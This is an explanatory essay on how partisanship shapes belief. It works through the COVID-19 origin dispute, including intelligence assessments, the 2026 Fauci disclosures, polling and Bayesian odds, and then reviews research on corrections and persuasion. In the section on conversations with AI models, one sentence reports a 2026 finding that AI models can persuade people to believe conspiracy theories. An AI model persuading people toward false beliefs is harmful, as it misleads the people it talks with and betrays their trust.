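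| One other US agency, 2023 | Undecided | |

The CIA was also undecided in 2023. CBS News' *CIA now says COVID most likely originated from a lab leak* reports that the agency changed its view after re-examining information it already had. The CIA has "low confidence" in the new assessment, which suggests that the evidence is thin, inconclusive or contradictory, and it still considers both origins plausible.

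ODNI attributes the agencies' disagreement largely to how they weigh intelligence reports, scientific papers and the gaps in each. The FBI and the Department of Energy reached the same conclusion for different reasons. If professional analysts can disagree like this, a member of the public can also take a side without party loyalty, by trusting scientists more than intelligence officers or the reverse.

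The WHO group reached its conclusion without seeing original raw data from any source, and without the Wuhan records it needed to assess a laboratory accident properly. Three members asked the group to leave their names off the report, and a fourth resigned. In *COVID's origins* (2026), a commentary in *Nature*, 23 of the original 27 members repeated that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin and that certainty is impossible without more data.

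### How a laboratory origin became a Republican claim

In February 2020 the Republican senator Tom Cotton suggested on Fox News that the virus might have come from a laboratory in Wuhan. *The Washington Post* called this a conspiracy theory that experts had already debunked. But the experts it quoted mainly rejected the idea that the virus was engineered or a weapon, and Cotton had not claimed to know that it was either. In 2021 the newspaper withdrew the terms "conspiracy theory" and "debunked", explaining that nobody had determined the virus's origin.

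Some scientists were just as dismissive. That same month, 27 of them signed a letter in the medical journal *The Lancet* condemning "conspiracy theories" that the virus did not have a natural origin. Peter Daszak, who organised the letter, ran EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit that had passed American research money to the Wuhan institute and was a partner in the DEFUSE proposal. The letter did not mention that connection. Facebook and YouTube later removed posts that promoted a laboratory origin.

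By spring, Trump and his secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, were saying that intelligence supported the theory. Once a Republican president was blaming a Chinese laboratory and well-known scientists were calling the idea a conspiracy theory, people on each side had a cue from someone they trusted.

Emails that ODNI released in 2026 show something of how this affected discussion of one piece of evidence. In September 2020 the virologist Li-Meng Yan published a report claiming that the virus was man-made. In its headline, The Daily Beast called it a "bogus study" and said that Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, was behind it. Government analysts had already begun to examine the report's arguments. One at the State Department called it "nonsense" and said it misread the science, while others at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a government research centre, thought some of it looked credible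 on a first reading. Bannon's involvement was a good reason to check the report carefully, but only a scientific objection like the State Department analyst's could show that it was wrong. Even then, only Yan's argument for engineering would have failed, and a natural virus could still have escaped from a laboratory.

### What scientists wrote privately

At the end of January 2020, Anthony Fauci, who ran the government's infectious disease institute, held urgent calls with virologists. His personal notes, which Republican Senator Rand Paul published in July 2026, include one warning that the mutations around the furin site "could not have occurred naturally". Others on the calls disagreed. NPR's *Rand Paul released Fauci's pandemic-era 'diary.'* quotes a later entry in which Fauci was "almost certain" that the virus had evolved naturally but was keeping an open mind about a leak.

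In March 2020 several of the scientists he had consulted published *The Proximal Origin of SARS-CoV-2*, which became one of the most cited papers of the pandemic. They concluded that the virus was not a laboratory construct and said they did not find any laboratory scenario plausible. Yet Sen. Rand Paul's office (2026) reports that in private messages one of them, Kristian Andersen, put the chance of a laboratory leak at 30%, and another, Edward Holmes, put it at 20% and later 10%.

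A scientist who gives a leak a 20% chance can honestly say that an animal origin is more likely, but not that a leak is implausible. If Andersen and Holmes gave these odds before they published, they hid a doubt that readers needed to know about, but if they gave them afterwards, they may have changed their minds as new information appeared. The summary by Paul's office doesn't date the estimates, and the same exchange of messages continued at least until the DEFUSE proposal leaked in 2021. Holmes, Andersen and two co-authors still defend an animal origin. *COVID conspiracy theories are making it harder to prevent the next pandemic* (Holmes, Rambaut and colleagues, 2025) cites the WHO group's findings in support.

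The early certainty probably reduced trust in scientists. A person who heard in 2020 that only conspiracy theorists suspected a laboratory leak, then heard in 2023 that the FBI did, had good reason to give the next confident announcement less weight. Pew's surveys show that Republicans' confidence in scientists fell sharply between 2020 and 2023. But Republicans were also angry about masks, school closures and vaccine rules in those years, so the surveys can't show how much of the fall came from the argument over the virus's origin.

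### A gap that nearly closed

Polls since 2020 have asked Americans whether the virus came from a laboratory, in varying words.

| When | Republicans | Democrats | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | 37% | 21% | 16 |
| Mid-2021 | 59% | 52% | 7 |
| 2023 | 72% | 42% | 30 |
| A later poll | 81% | 40% | 41 |

The first figures come from Pew, which asked whether the virus arose naturally or was made in a laboratory, intentionally or by accident. People who suspected that a natural virus had escaped from a laboratory had no suitable answer. Politico and Harvard's 2021 poll was about a leak, which could involve a natural or a man-made virus. Some of the rise in both parties is therefore probably due to the different question.

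The change of wording doesn't so easily explain why the share rose by 31 points among Democrats and only 22 among Republicans. By mid-2021, the people Democrats tended to trust had changed what they were saying, though there was little new evidence about the virus itself. Trump had left office, and WHO's director-general had said that a joint mission with China had not done enough to rule out a leak. In May, a group of scientists wrote in *Science* that both explanations remained viable, Biden ordered the intelligence agencies to look into them, and Facebook stopped removing claims that the virus was man-made.

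Only months after Trump left office, many Democrats accepted a claim he had promoted. This fits better with the suggestion that a group can change its mind quickly once people it trusts have made the other answer respectable. It is hard to reconcile with the idea that people cling to whatever answer marks them as loyal. Democrats may also have been hearing the full case for a lab leak for the first time.

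The parties then moved apart again. Between 2021 and 2023 the Democratic figure fell by 10 points, although the FBI and the Department of Energy had publicly favoured a laboratory origin. The Republican figure rose by 13 points, although the most detailed studies of the market had appeared in 2022. Each party moved towards the experts it was more inclined to trust, and also towards the answer its politicians preferred, so we can't tell from the polls which mattered more. Neither party is unanimous, with 81% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats choosing a laboratory origin. Ashish Jha, who coordinated Biden's response to the pandemic, told CNN in 2026 that he had come to think a leak more likely, but stressed that nobody in the United States knows for certain.

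### The disclosures of 2026

On 18 June 2026, as she was leaving office, Trump's director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, released a collection of documents titled *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*. She accused Fauci of manipulating intelligence assessments and lying to Congress. Her office, ODNI, stated in *Press Releases 2026* (2026) that people now "widely" view research at the Wuhan institute as the source of the pandemic.

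The 67 documents support much less than that. The researcher Renée DiResta goes through the accusations one at a time in *Tulsi Gabbard's Fauci Files Don't Prove What She Says They Prove* (2026). She points out that American money did reach coronavirus research in Wuhan, but nothing in the files connects that research to the virus that caused the pandemic. Fauci did suggest scientists for the agencies to consult, but an official then questioned whether analysts should take such suggestions from a policymaker. When colleagues were choosing outside reviewers for their assessment in July 2021, they rejected Fauci because many people would think he had a conflict of interest.

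U.S. Right to Know, a group that has spent years suing for records about a possible laboratory origin, reached a view similar to DiResta's. Their agreement matters because DiResta is a sharp critic of Gabbard, and a reader might suspect her of looking only for faults. In *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab's conditions were ripe*, the group says that Gabbard's press release "went further" than the documents appear to. It found more of interest in a May 2020 assessment from Lawrence Livermore, whose analysts thought that the institute had everything needed for an accidental release of a modified virus.

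The Livermore analysts gave "equal weight" to three scenarios: natural emergence, the escape of a natural virus from a laboratory, and the escape of a modified one. If that meant a one in three chance for each, they thought a laboratory origin was twice as likely as natural emergence. But much of that result comes from how they divided the possibilities. If they had split natural emergence into infection at a market and infection on a farm, and counted a laboratory escape as one scenario, equal weights would have made natural emergence twice as likely as a laboratory origin.

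Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, published more than 1,100 pages of Fauci's notes in late July and called Fauci to testify on 29 July. More than 150 infectious disease experts and other scientists signed a letter calling the charges against Fauci absurd (Neergaard and Swenson, 2026, *Fauci's diary shows he thought Covid could be man-made*). At the hearing, Fauci invoked the Fifth Amendment, the constitutional right not to incriminate oneself, more than 100 times. He said he did so because Paul wanted him to say "something, anything" that could put him in prison (Popli, 2026, *Fauci Pleads the Fifth at Senate Hearing on COVID*). Biden had pardoned Fauci in 2025, but some Republicans said prosecutors could still charge him over any false statement at the hearing. A week later, the committee voted along party lines to hold him in contempt of Congress.

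Part of the dispute is over the meaning of "gain-of-function" research. Republicans say that Fauci lied when he denied funding it in Wuhan. In its broad sense, the term covers any experiment that gives a virus new abilities. Fauci says he was using a narrower definition, limited to especially risky work on viruses that could cause a pandemic. Experts also disagree, and their positions don't always follow their views on the virus's origin. Richard Ebright, a longstanding critic of the Wuhan institute, says the work clearly qualified, while Chan, who is sympathetic to a laboratory origin, disputes the label.

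### The same papers, read two ways

| What happened | Fauci's accusers | His defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists privately raised engineering in early 2020 | He knew of serious doubts and hid them | Scientists considered an idea and mostly dropped it |
| He suggested experts to the agencies in 2021 | He steered analysts towards his allies | He gave advice, and analysts treated it with caution |
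| He refused to answer in 2026 | He has something to hide | His lawyers expected a prosecution whatever he said |

Much of this evidence is about as likely whether Fauci is guilty or innocent. A guilty man would probably refuse to answer questions, but so would an innocent man whose questioner had publicly promised to jail him. Some documents are more useful. The email showing that officials rejected Fauci as a reviewer counts against Gabbard's charge, because they would be unlikely to have done that if he had been controlling their work. A message in which Fauci asked the head of the National Institutes of Health to delete an email counts against him, at least on whether he wanted to keep some discussions private.

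Politicians responded similarly to the CIA's change of view. Cotton welcomed it in January 2025 as support for a leak. In May 2026 a CIA officer, James Erdman, told Paul's committee that analysts had reached the same conclusion several times since 2021 and that managers had altered or buried it, though he had found no explicit evidence of a coordinated cover-up. The agency called his testimony "dishonest political theater". In Rev's transcript of the session, *COVID-19 Whistleblower Hearing*, Paul calls the assessment that Cotton had praised "a cleanup operation" by the outgoing Biden administration, treating even an official conclusion that agreed with him as a sign of a cover-up.

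Whether Fauci told the truth about the grants he approved has almost no bearing on where the virus came from. Even if he lied about all of them, the early cases clustered around the market, and the Wuhan institute was working on bat viruses with poor precautions. The virologist Felicia Goodrum told NPR that the early questions about a leak were normal scientific questioning, but that people now treat them as a sign of guilt. Another virologist, Jesse Bloom, told NPR that researchers should keep investigating with an open mind.

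### Multiplying the odds

Careful people who try to calculate the answer can also reach very different conclusions. Rootclaim, a company founded by the Israeli entrepreneur Saar Wilf, uses Bayes' rule to analyse disputed questions. It had concluded that a laboratory was the more likely source, and it offered to bet $100,000 on its conclusions. Peter Miller, who favoured an animal origin, accepted, and the two sides debated for more than 15 hours in front of two judges with scientific training. In early 2024 both judges decided for Miller. Rootclaim paid but did not change its conclusion.

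The writer Scott Alexander collected odds from six people, including both debaters and both judges. The highest and lowest differed by about 23 orders of magnitude. Excluding Miller's figure, which was deliberately extreme, they still differed by a factor of around ten million.

A few ordinary disagreements can produce differences that large. The next table illustrates this with invented numbers. Each analyst starts with the odds that any new pandemic came from a laboratory rather than an animal, then multiplies or divides those odds for each piece of evidence.

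| | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting odds, laboratory to animal | 1 to 20 | 1 to 5 |
| The outbreak began in Wuhan | × 10 | × 40 |
| Early cases clustered at the market | ÷ 500 | ÷ 5 |
| The virus has a furin site | × 2 | × 10 |
| Nobody has found an infected animal | × 2 | × 3 |
| Final odds, laboratory to animal | 1 to 250 | 48 to 1 |

Analyst A puts the chance that the virus came from a laboratory at 0.4%, and Analyst B puts it at 98%. Yet they agree on which origin each piece of evidence supports. Most of the difference comes from how much weight they give the market evidence. If B accepted A's figure for that evidence and changed nothing else, B's estimate would fall to 32%.

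The market was also central to the real debate. Miller argued that an outbreak from a laboratory would have been very unlikely to appear first at one of the few places in Wuhan that sold live wild mammals. Wilf replied that a crowded market is a good place for any virus to spread, and that doctors who had heard about the market looked for cases there.

Worobey's figure of one in 10,000 shows why the second point matters. Suppose the cluster is certain to appear if the virus came from the market, and has a one in 10,000 chance of appearing if it came from a laboratory. Seeing the cluster then divides the odds of a laboratory origin by 10,000. Now suppose there is also a 5% chance that doctors searched so unevenly that they would have found such a cluster wherever the outbreak began. The chance of seeing the cluster after a laboratory leak rises to slightly over 5%, so this small doubt about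 the data reduces the factor from 10,000 to about 20.

Multiplying also assumes that each item is separate evidence. The positive swabs and the early cases both point to the market, but if investigators concentrated on the market from the start, the same bias could have affected both. Someone who counts them as fully independent will be too confident in an animal origin. The furin site and the DEFUSE proposal also overlap, because the proposal matters mainly as an explanation for the site, so counting them as independent signs of engineering overstates the case for engineering.

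### When a partisan makes the claim

Many people who dismissed a laboratory origin in 2020 were reacting partly to who was promoting it. They had some reason to be wary, since Trump had a political interest in blaming China whether or not a laboratory was responsible. That interest was a reason to disregard his claims, but it wasn't evidence against a laboratory origin.

Suppose a politician would blame a laboratory for COVID-19 90% of the time if it was responsible and 80% of the time if it wasn't. The accusation multiplies the odds that a laboratory was responsible by 90 divided by 80, or about 1.1. A reader who initially thought there was a 30% chance of this should move to about 33%. The accusation should make the reader less convinced only if the politician is more likely to make it when it is false than when it is true, and disliking the politician is no reason to think that.

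A Republican who hears Democrats defend Fauci likewise learns almost nothing about the origin of the virus, because Democrats would probably defend him wherever it came from.

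## What makes people weigh evidence more evenly

People may reject a sound report on a disputed fact because they don't know the evidence behind it, want it to be wrong, or distrust whoever wrote it. A remedy for one of these problems may not help with the others. For example, a fact-check supplies missing information but gives readers who distrust fact-checkers no new reason to believe them.

### Corrections and the backfire effect

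For some years, many people thought that correcting a false belief was likely to strengthen it, an idea that came largely from *When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010). In autumn 2005, 130 American students read a mock news report of a speech in which President George W. Bush warned that Iraq might have passed weapons to terrorists. Some students' reports added that an official investigation had found no stockpiles of banned weapons in Iraq at the time of the 2003 invasion. All then said whether they agreed that Iraq had possessed such weapons but had hidden or destroyed them just before American troops arrived.

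The following spring, the researchers used the same method with Bush's claim that his tax cuts had increased government revenue, which nearly all economists rejected. The table shows the share of students who agreed with each false claim.

| Claim | Conservatives, no correction | Conservatives, correction | Other students, no correction | Other students, correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq had banned weapons | 32% | 64% | 22% | 13% |
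| The tax cuts raised revenue | 36% | 67% | 31% | 28% |

Nyhan and Reifler called this a backfire effect. They suggested that people who argue hard against unwelcome information can end up with more reasons for their view than they had before.

But the Iraq result came from only 33 conservatives and the tax result from 60, so a few students could have changed these figures a lot. The wording of the original Iraq question may also have contributed, since a student who was sure that the weapons existed, and then read that investigators had found none, might sincerely conclude that Iraq had hidden them. When the researchers repeated the Iraq experiment with simpler wording, the correction made conservatives less likely to believe the claim. They also corrected a false claim that suited liberals, that Bush had banned stem cell research, and this had no clear effect on liberals.

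Wood and Porter (2016), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, looked for the effect on a much larger scale, running five experiments with more than 10,100 people. They corrected claims on 52 issues, choosing divisive ones where backfire seemed most likely. None of the corrections backfired. Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018) reports that corrections made beliefs more accurate on 85% of the issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives. People's politics affected how far their beliefs moved on most issues, but not the direction.

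In *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, Nyhan (2021) now agrees that backfire effects are extremely rare and says that press coverage exaggerated the original finding.

### Both sides usually move the same way

In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), the political scientist Alexander Coppock argues that when people on opposite sides receive the same information, they move in the same direction and by about the same amount. In one of the experiments behind this claim, people read a newspaper article in which the Republican senator Rand Paul argued for a flat income tax. Democrats and Republicans started far apart, and both moved towards Paul's position by half a point to one point on a seven-point scale. This happened among about 1,000 online workers and again among people who worked in or around policymaking. Coppock estimates that an article or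 advertisement typically shifts opinion by about 5 percentage points, and that a third to a half of that shift remains after ten days.

A remedy can make people's beliefs more accurate without narrowing the gap between the parties, because the gap stays the same if both sides move equally in the same direction. A gap that persists after a correction therefore doesn't mean the correction failed.

Coppock's claim covers arguments and evidence but not party cues. In Yale Alumni Magazine's *Don't argue, just talk data*, Coppock warns that these cues are more likely to shut discussion down. The exception is large because most political messages outside experiments come from someone with a known party. Also, many of the experiments measured support for policies rather than belief in facts.

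### Why false beliefs return

The best evidence on how long corrections last comes from the 2020 presidential campaign. *Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation* (Coppock, Gross and colleagues, 2023) describes eight experiments with 17,681 people. The researchers used 21 false claims then circulating and the fact-checks published by PolitiFact, a nonpartisan organisation. For each topic, participants saw the false claim alone, the claim followed by the fact-check, or neither, and then rated the claim from 0 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true).

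Seeing a false claim raised belief in it by 4.3 points, and seeing a fact-check lowered belief by 10.5. People who saw both therefore believed the claim about 6 points less than people who saw neither. About two-thirds of that difference remained a week later, and half remained after more than two weeks.

Fact-checks worked on supporters of both parties, but Democrats changed their beliefs more than Republicans when a fact-check contradicted a claim that suited their own side. This could happen even if Democrats were no less biased. Coppock and colleagues suggest that Republicans may have come across their side's false claims more often before the experiment, or that Democrats may have trusted PolitiFact more.

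People who keep repeating a false claim can also weaken the effect of correcting it. In April 2011, Barack Obama released his full birth certificate to answer the false story that he was born abroad. Nyhan reports that the share of Americans who believed he was born in the United States rose at once, then fell back to its old level by 2012. People in both parties believe such claims. In a March 2018 poll, 66% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans accepted the unsupported claim that Russia had tampered with vote counts in the 2016 election.

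Most people who see a false story never see the correction. Before the 2016 election, fact-checkers examined some articles from untrustworthy websites, but only 3% of Americans who read one of those articles also read the fact-check. At that rate, a fact-check that lowers its readers' belief by 10 points would lower the average among everyone who read the false article by 0.3 points. Nyhan concludes that discouraging leaders from making false claims would help more. That fits the evidence on election fraud, though leaders who benefit from a claim have little reason to give it up.

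### Why votes do not follow

In the 2020 experiments, fact-checks changed people's feelings about the politicians and groups concerned by less than a quarter of a point out of 100. Nyhan, Porter and colleagues found the same in *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, which tested fact-checks during the 2016 campaign. They countered Donald Trump's description of rising crime with official figures showing a long decline. This made his supporters' beliefs about crime more accurate, even when they also read a statement from his campaign chairman attacking the figures. A fact-check on unemployment, shown on the night of a presidential debate, also made beliefs more accurate. Neither fact-check measurably changed people's opinions of Trump.

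An experiment on the Affordable Care Act, Obama's health care law, suggests that evidence can change partisans' views of a policy without changing their overall view of the politician behind it. Kim (2025), in *Evidence Can Change Partisan Minds but Less So in Hostile Contexts*, gave 1,514 people in May 2016 either an unrelated article or one arguing that the law was speeding up or slowing down the growth of health costs. Supporters of both parties moved towards the argument they read, changing their beliefs about costs, their support for the law and their rating of how Obama had handled health care, but not their overall rating of Obama.

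This needn't be irrational. The cost of health care is good evidence for judging a health care law but only weak evidence for judging a whole presidency. Similarly, a voter who likes a candidate's tax plans has no strong reason to switch because the candidate was wrong about crime. By contrast, what Republicans learned about immigrants in Dallas bore directly on their reasons for wanting deportation. Voters may also expect politicians to exaggerate, in which case they learn little from one more false statement. But people can also protect an opinion by reinterpreting a fact, as both parties did over the Iraq war.

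Most of the effects in Kim's experiment had disappeared when the same people answered again after 80 and 160 days. People forgot welcome and unwelcome information at about the same rate, so selective memory doesn't seem to explain why opinions drift back.

### Taking the hostility out

In August 2018, Kim ran a second experiment about the health care law, with 4,506 people, to test whether anger at the other party makes people worse at using evidence. Before reading articles about the law, some partisans wrote about why they were dissatisfied with their own party. Others wrote about why they preferred it and disliked the other one, which widened the gap between their ratings of the two parties by 6 or 7 points out of 100. The articles were either polite or presented the same evidence with insults, such as calling Republicans in Washington "idiotic".

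The next table shows how many percentage points people's opinion of the law moved towards the article's position. The calm setting combines criticism of one's own party with a polite article, and the hostile settings include hostile writing, insults or both.

| | Calm setting | Hostile settings |
|---|---|---|
| Article that suited the reader's party | 4 | 7 |
| Article that went against it | 6 | 3 |

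In the calm setting, the articles brought the parties about 2 points closer together, although chance could explain a change that small. In the hostile settings, they pushed the parties about 5 points further apart. Beliefs about health costs followed a similar pattern.

Kim assigned the settings at random, so the experiment is unusually good evidence that a directional motive affects how people respond to information. Trust could still explain part of the result. People may find a writer who insults them less reliable, and someone who has just listed the other party's faults may be more suspicious of an article that helps it. But insults can't be the whole explanation, because Republicans who had written about their dislike of Democrats were unmoved by a polite article in favour of the law, while Republicans who had criticised their own party moved 6 points.

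Everyone with a party affiliation did one of the two writing tasks, so the comparison alone can't show whether hostility did harm or self-criticism helped. The first experiment had no writing task and gave results much like those of the calm setting, which suggests that hostility did harm. Kim measured opinions only once in the second experiment, so nobody knows how long the difference lasts. All the participants were online workers, and the subject was a single law. But writers lose nothing by leaving out insults, and the evidence is good enough to act on.

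*Change my view*, a 2026 conference paper in the philosophy of science, also found that people were more likely to revise their beliefs when an exchange included concession and empathy, and less likely when it included direct challenge. This is a correlation, and people may concede more readily to opponents who already seem open-minded.

### Giving people a reason to be right

Paying people for correct answers shrinks party gaps in surveys and can also reduce partisan bias in how they judge news. In four experiments reported in 2023, Steve Rathje and colleagues asked 3,364 Americans to judge whether political headlines were true. Paying for right answers reduced partisan bias by about 30%, mainly because people became more willing to believe true headlines that suited the other party. A message that encouraged accuracy without payment also helped. When the researchers instead paid people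 to pick out headlines that their political allies would like, accuracy fell.

People can judge unwelcome headlines more fairly than they usually do, but payment is less promising as a remedy. Nobody pays voters to read the news carefully, and there is little reason to expect the effect to outlast the payment. Some participants may also give the answer they think the researcher wants. Nyhan and colleagues cite an experiment by Kabir Khanna and Gaurav Sood in which people who were paid gave more correct answers but also thought the study less fair. According to Nyhan, payment changes answers only modestly on the best-known disputes.

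Prompts can sometimes have the same effect at no cost. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2015 experiment by Toby Bolsen and James Druckman on fracking and carbon nanotubes, a material made of tiny carbon cylinders. Reading politicised information about the science lowered support for these technologies. Warning people about such information, correcting it, or asking them to weigh everything evenly all raised support again. Most people had probably thought little about either technology, and the same prompts may have less effect on issues where people took sides years ago.

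Another approach is to remove the opportunity for bias instead of the motive, for example by having people rate studies without knowing the results. Some scientific journals do this by accepting studies based on their plans, before anyone has collected the data. This is harder for newspaper readers because the headline usually states the result. Including percentages in a table of results also makes it harder for people to misread the table in a way that suits their views.

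Tyler Hubeny, the psychologist who ran the Team Spain and Team Greece experiments, told the Association for Psychological Science that few remedies work against the part of partisan bias that comes from wanting certain claims to be true. Researchers first need to know more about why people want this. The payment and hostility experiments show that the motive can weaken for a few minutes, but nobody has shown how to make the change last a year.

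### Messages from people with nothing to gain

A correction is more persuasive when it comes from someone the reader has reason to believe. This matters especially in elections, where the officials who could settle a doubt are often the ones under suspicion. In 2025, John Carey and colleagues reported on messages that increased confidence in elections in the United States and Brazil. Some explained in advance how officials keep elections secure. Others quoted people who vouched for a result their own side had reason to dislike, such as Republicans who defended the 2020 count.

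Both kinds of message fit the three-belief model of how people come to suspect fraud. A voter who learns how officials check ballots may decide that elections are harder to steal than they thought, which changes one of the beliefs that make a surprising defeat look like fraud. A Republican's word that a Democrat won fairly is better evidence than a Democrat's, because a Democrat would probably say so in any case. However, a message that people hear once has to compete with a leader who says the opposite every week.

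### Conversations with an AI model

Unlike a fact-check, which usually answers a single claim, a conversation can address every reason someone has for a belief. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with OpenAI's AI model GPT-4 Turbo. Participants explained the theory and their reasons for believing it, and the model answered those reasons with evidence. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction was still there two months later, whereas ordinary fact-checks lose about half their effect in two weeks.

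In 2025, Esther Boissin and colleagues found that such conversations also work when people think they are talking to a human. This suggests that the arguments matter more than any special trust in machines. But Costello and colleagues reported in 2026 that AI models can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories, so whether these conversations make people more accurate depends on the model's instructions.

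It may also depend on whether people think the model is biased against their side. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested this with 2,144 Americans in December 2025 and January 2026. Each participant held at least one of six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Participants discussed one they held with ChatGPT over three rounds, and ChatGPT had instructions to persuade them without making anything up.

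Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned against their party. A stronger version of this message added true information about OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's political donations or statements, and a photograph of him with a politician from the other party.

| Warning before the conversation | Average fall in agreement, on a scale from 0 to 4 |
|---|---|
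| None | 1.20 |
| Training data leaned against the reader's party | 0.93 |
| The same, plus information about Altman | 0.86 |

The stronger warning cut the effect by 28%, with a plausible range of 16% to 40%. Without a warning, 34% of people gave up the belief entirely, compared with 22% after the stronger warning. A general warning that AI systems can be biased, with no mention of a party, made no measurable difference. The effect of the partisan warnings did not clearly differ between Democrats and Republicans.

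People who read the stronger warning wrote and argued more. DiGiuseppe and Robison think this fits a directional motive better than a loss of interest. But a person who only wanted the truth would also question a source more closely after hearing that it might be slanted. Some of the six beliefs also mix facts with values. One is that a government in financial difficulty should cut spending as a household would. The researchers questioned people only right after the conversation, so they can't say how long the persuasion or the effect of the warning lasts.

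Even after the stronger warning, the conversations kept nearly three-quarters of their effect. That is encouraging, but people may eventually face more than one short message. If party leaders spend years telling supporters that a chatbot works for the other side, many supporters may never talk to it.

If AI models reasoned as people do, researchers could test remedies on them much more cheaply than on people. Pate and colleagues gave ten models the materials from four experiments on motivated reasoning, which had originally involved 8,558 people. The models' answers did not follow the human pattern. Across the experiments, the correlation between the models' average opinions and people's ranged from about −0.3 to 0.5, and several models declined to answer so often that Pate's team had to leave them out of some comparisons.

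These were smaller models, not their makers' most capable ones, and in the main tests the researchers did not tell them to play a role. Earlier researchers have found something like motivated reasoning in models told to adopt a political identity. The result also does not mean the models are impartial. Pate and colleagues note that many models lean to the left, and a model can have a slant without bending evidence towards a party's position, as people tend to.

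### What a reader can do alone

People who want to be accurate can use some of these ideas without a researcher. One is to decide, before looking at the evidence, what would change their mind. Someone who thinks crime is rising might write down that a fall in both the police figures and the survey of victims, two years in a row, would persuade them otherwise. This sets the threshold for accepting evidence before they know which side it will help. The condition has to be something that could realistically happen. A person who would accept an animal origin for COVID-19 only if the Chinese government published every laboratory record has set a condition that is unlikely to be met. Writing the condition down also helps, since some Trump voters who said in 2020 that they would accept defeat in court seem to have changed their minds once it came.

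Giving odds makes it easier to change one's mind by degrees. Someone who has said "70%" can move to 60% without the embarrassment of admitting a mistake, which someone who has said "true" would face. Odds also make bias visible over time. Suppose a Democrat gives a probability of 80% to 50 claims that suit Democrats and 50 that suit Republicans, and later finds that 30 of the first group and 45 of the second were true. Altogether, 75 of the 100 were true, which is close to her estimate, so a single score would make her judgement look good. Separate scores would show that the claims she liked were true only 60% of the time and the ones she disliked were true 90% of the time.

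The most direct way to check one's judgment of a study is to ask how one would have judged it if the result had gone the other way. Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested this in 1984, using studies of the death penalty like those in the 1979 experiment. Telling students to be fair and unbiased did not help. Students judged the studies much more evenly when they asked themselves at each step whether they would have given the same rating if the study had found the opposite.

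If readers ask this question and still object to an unwelcome study, they should check whether the same objection applies to the favourable studies.
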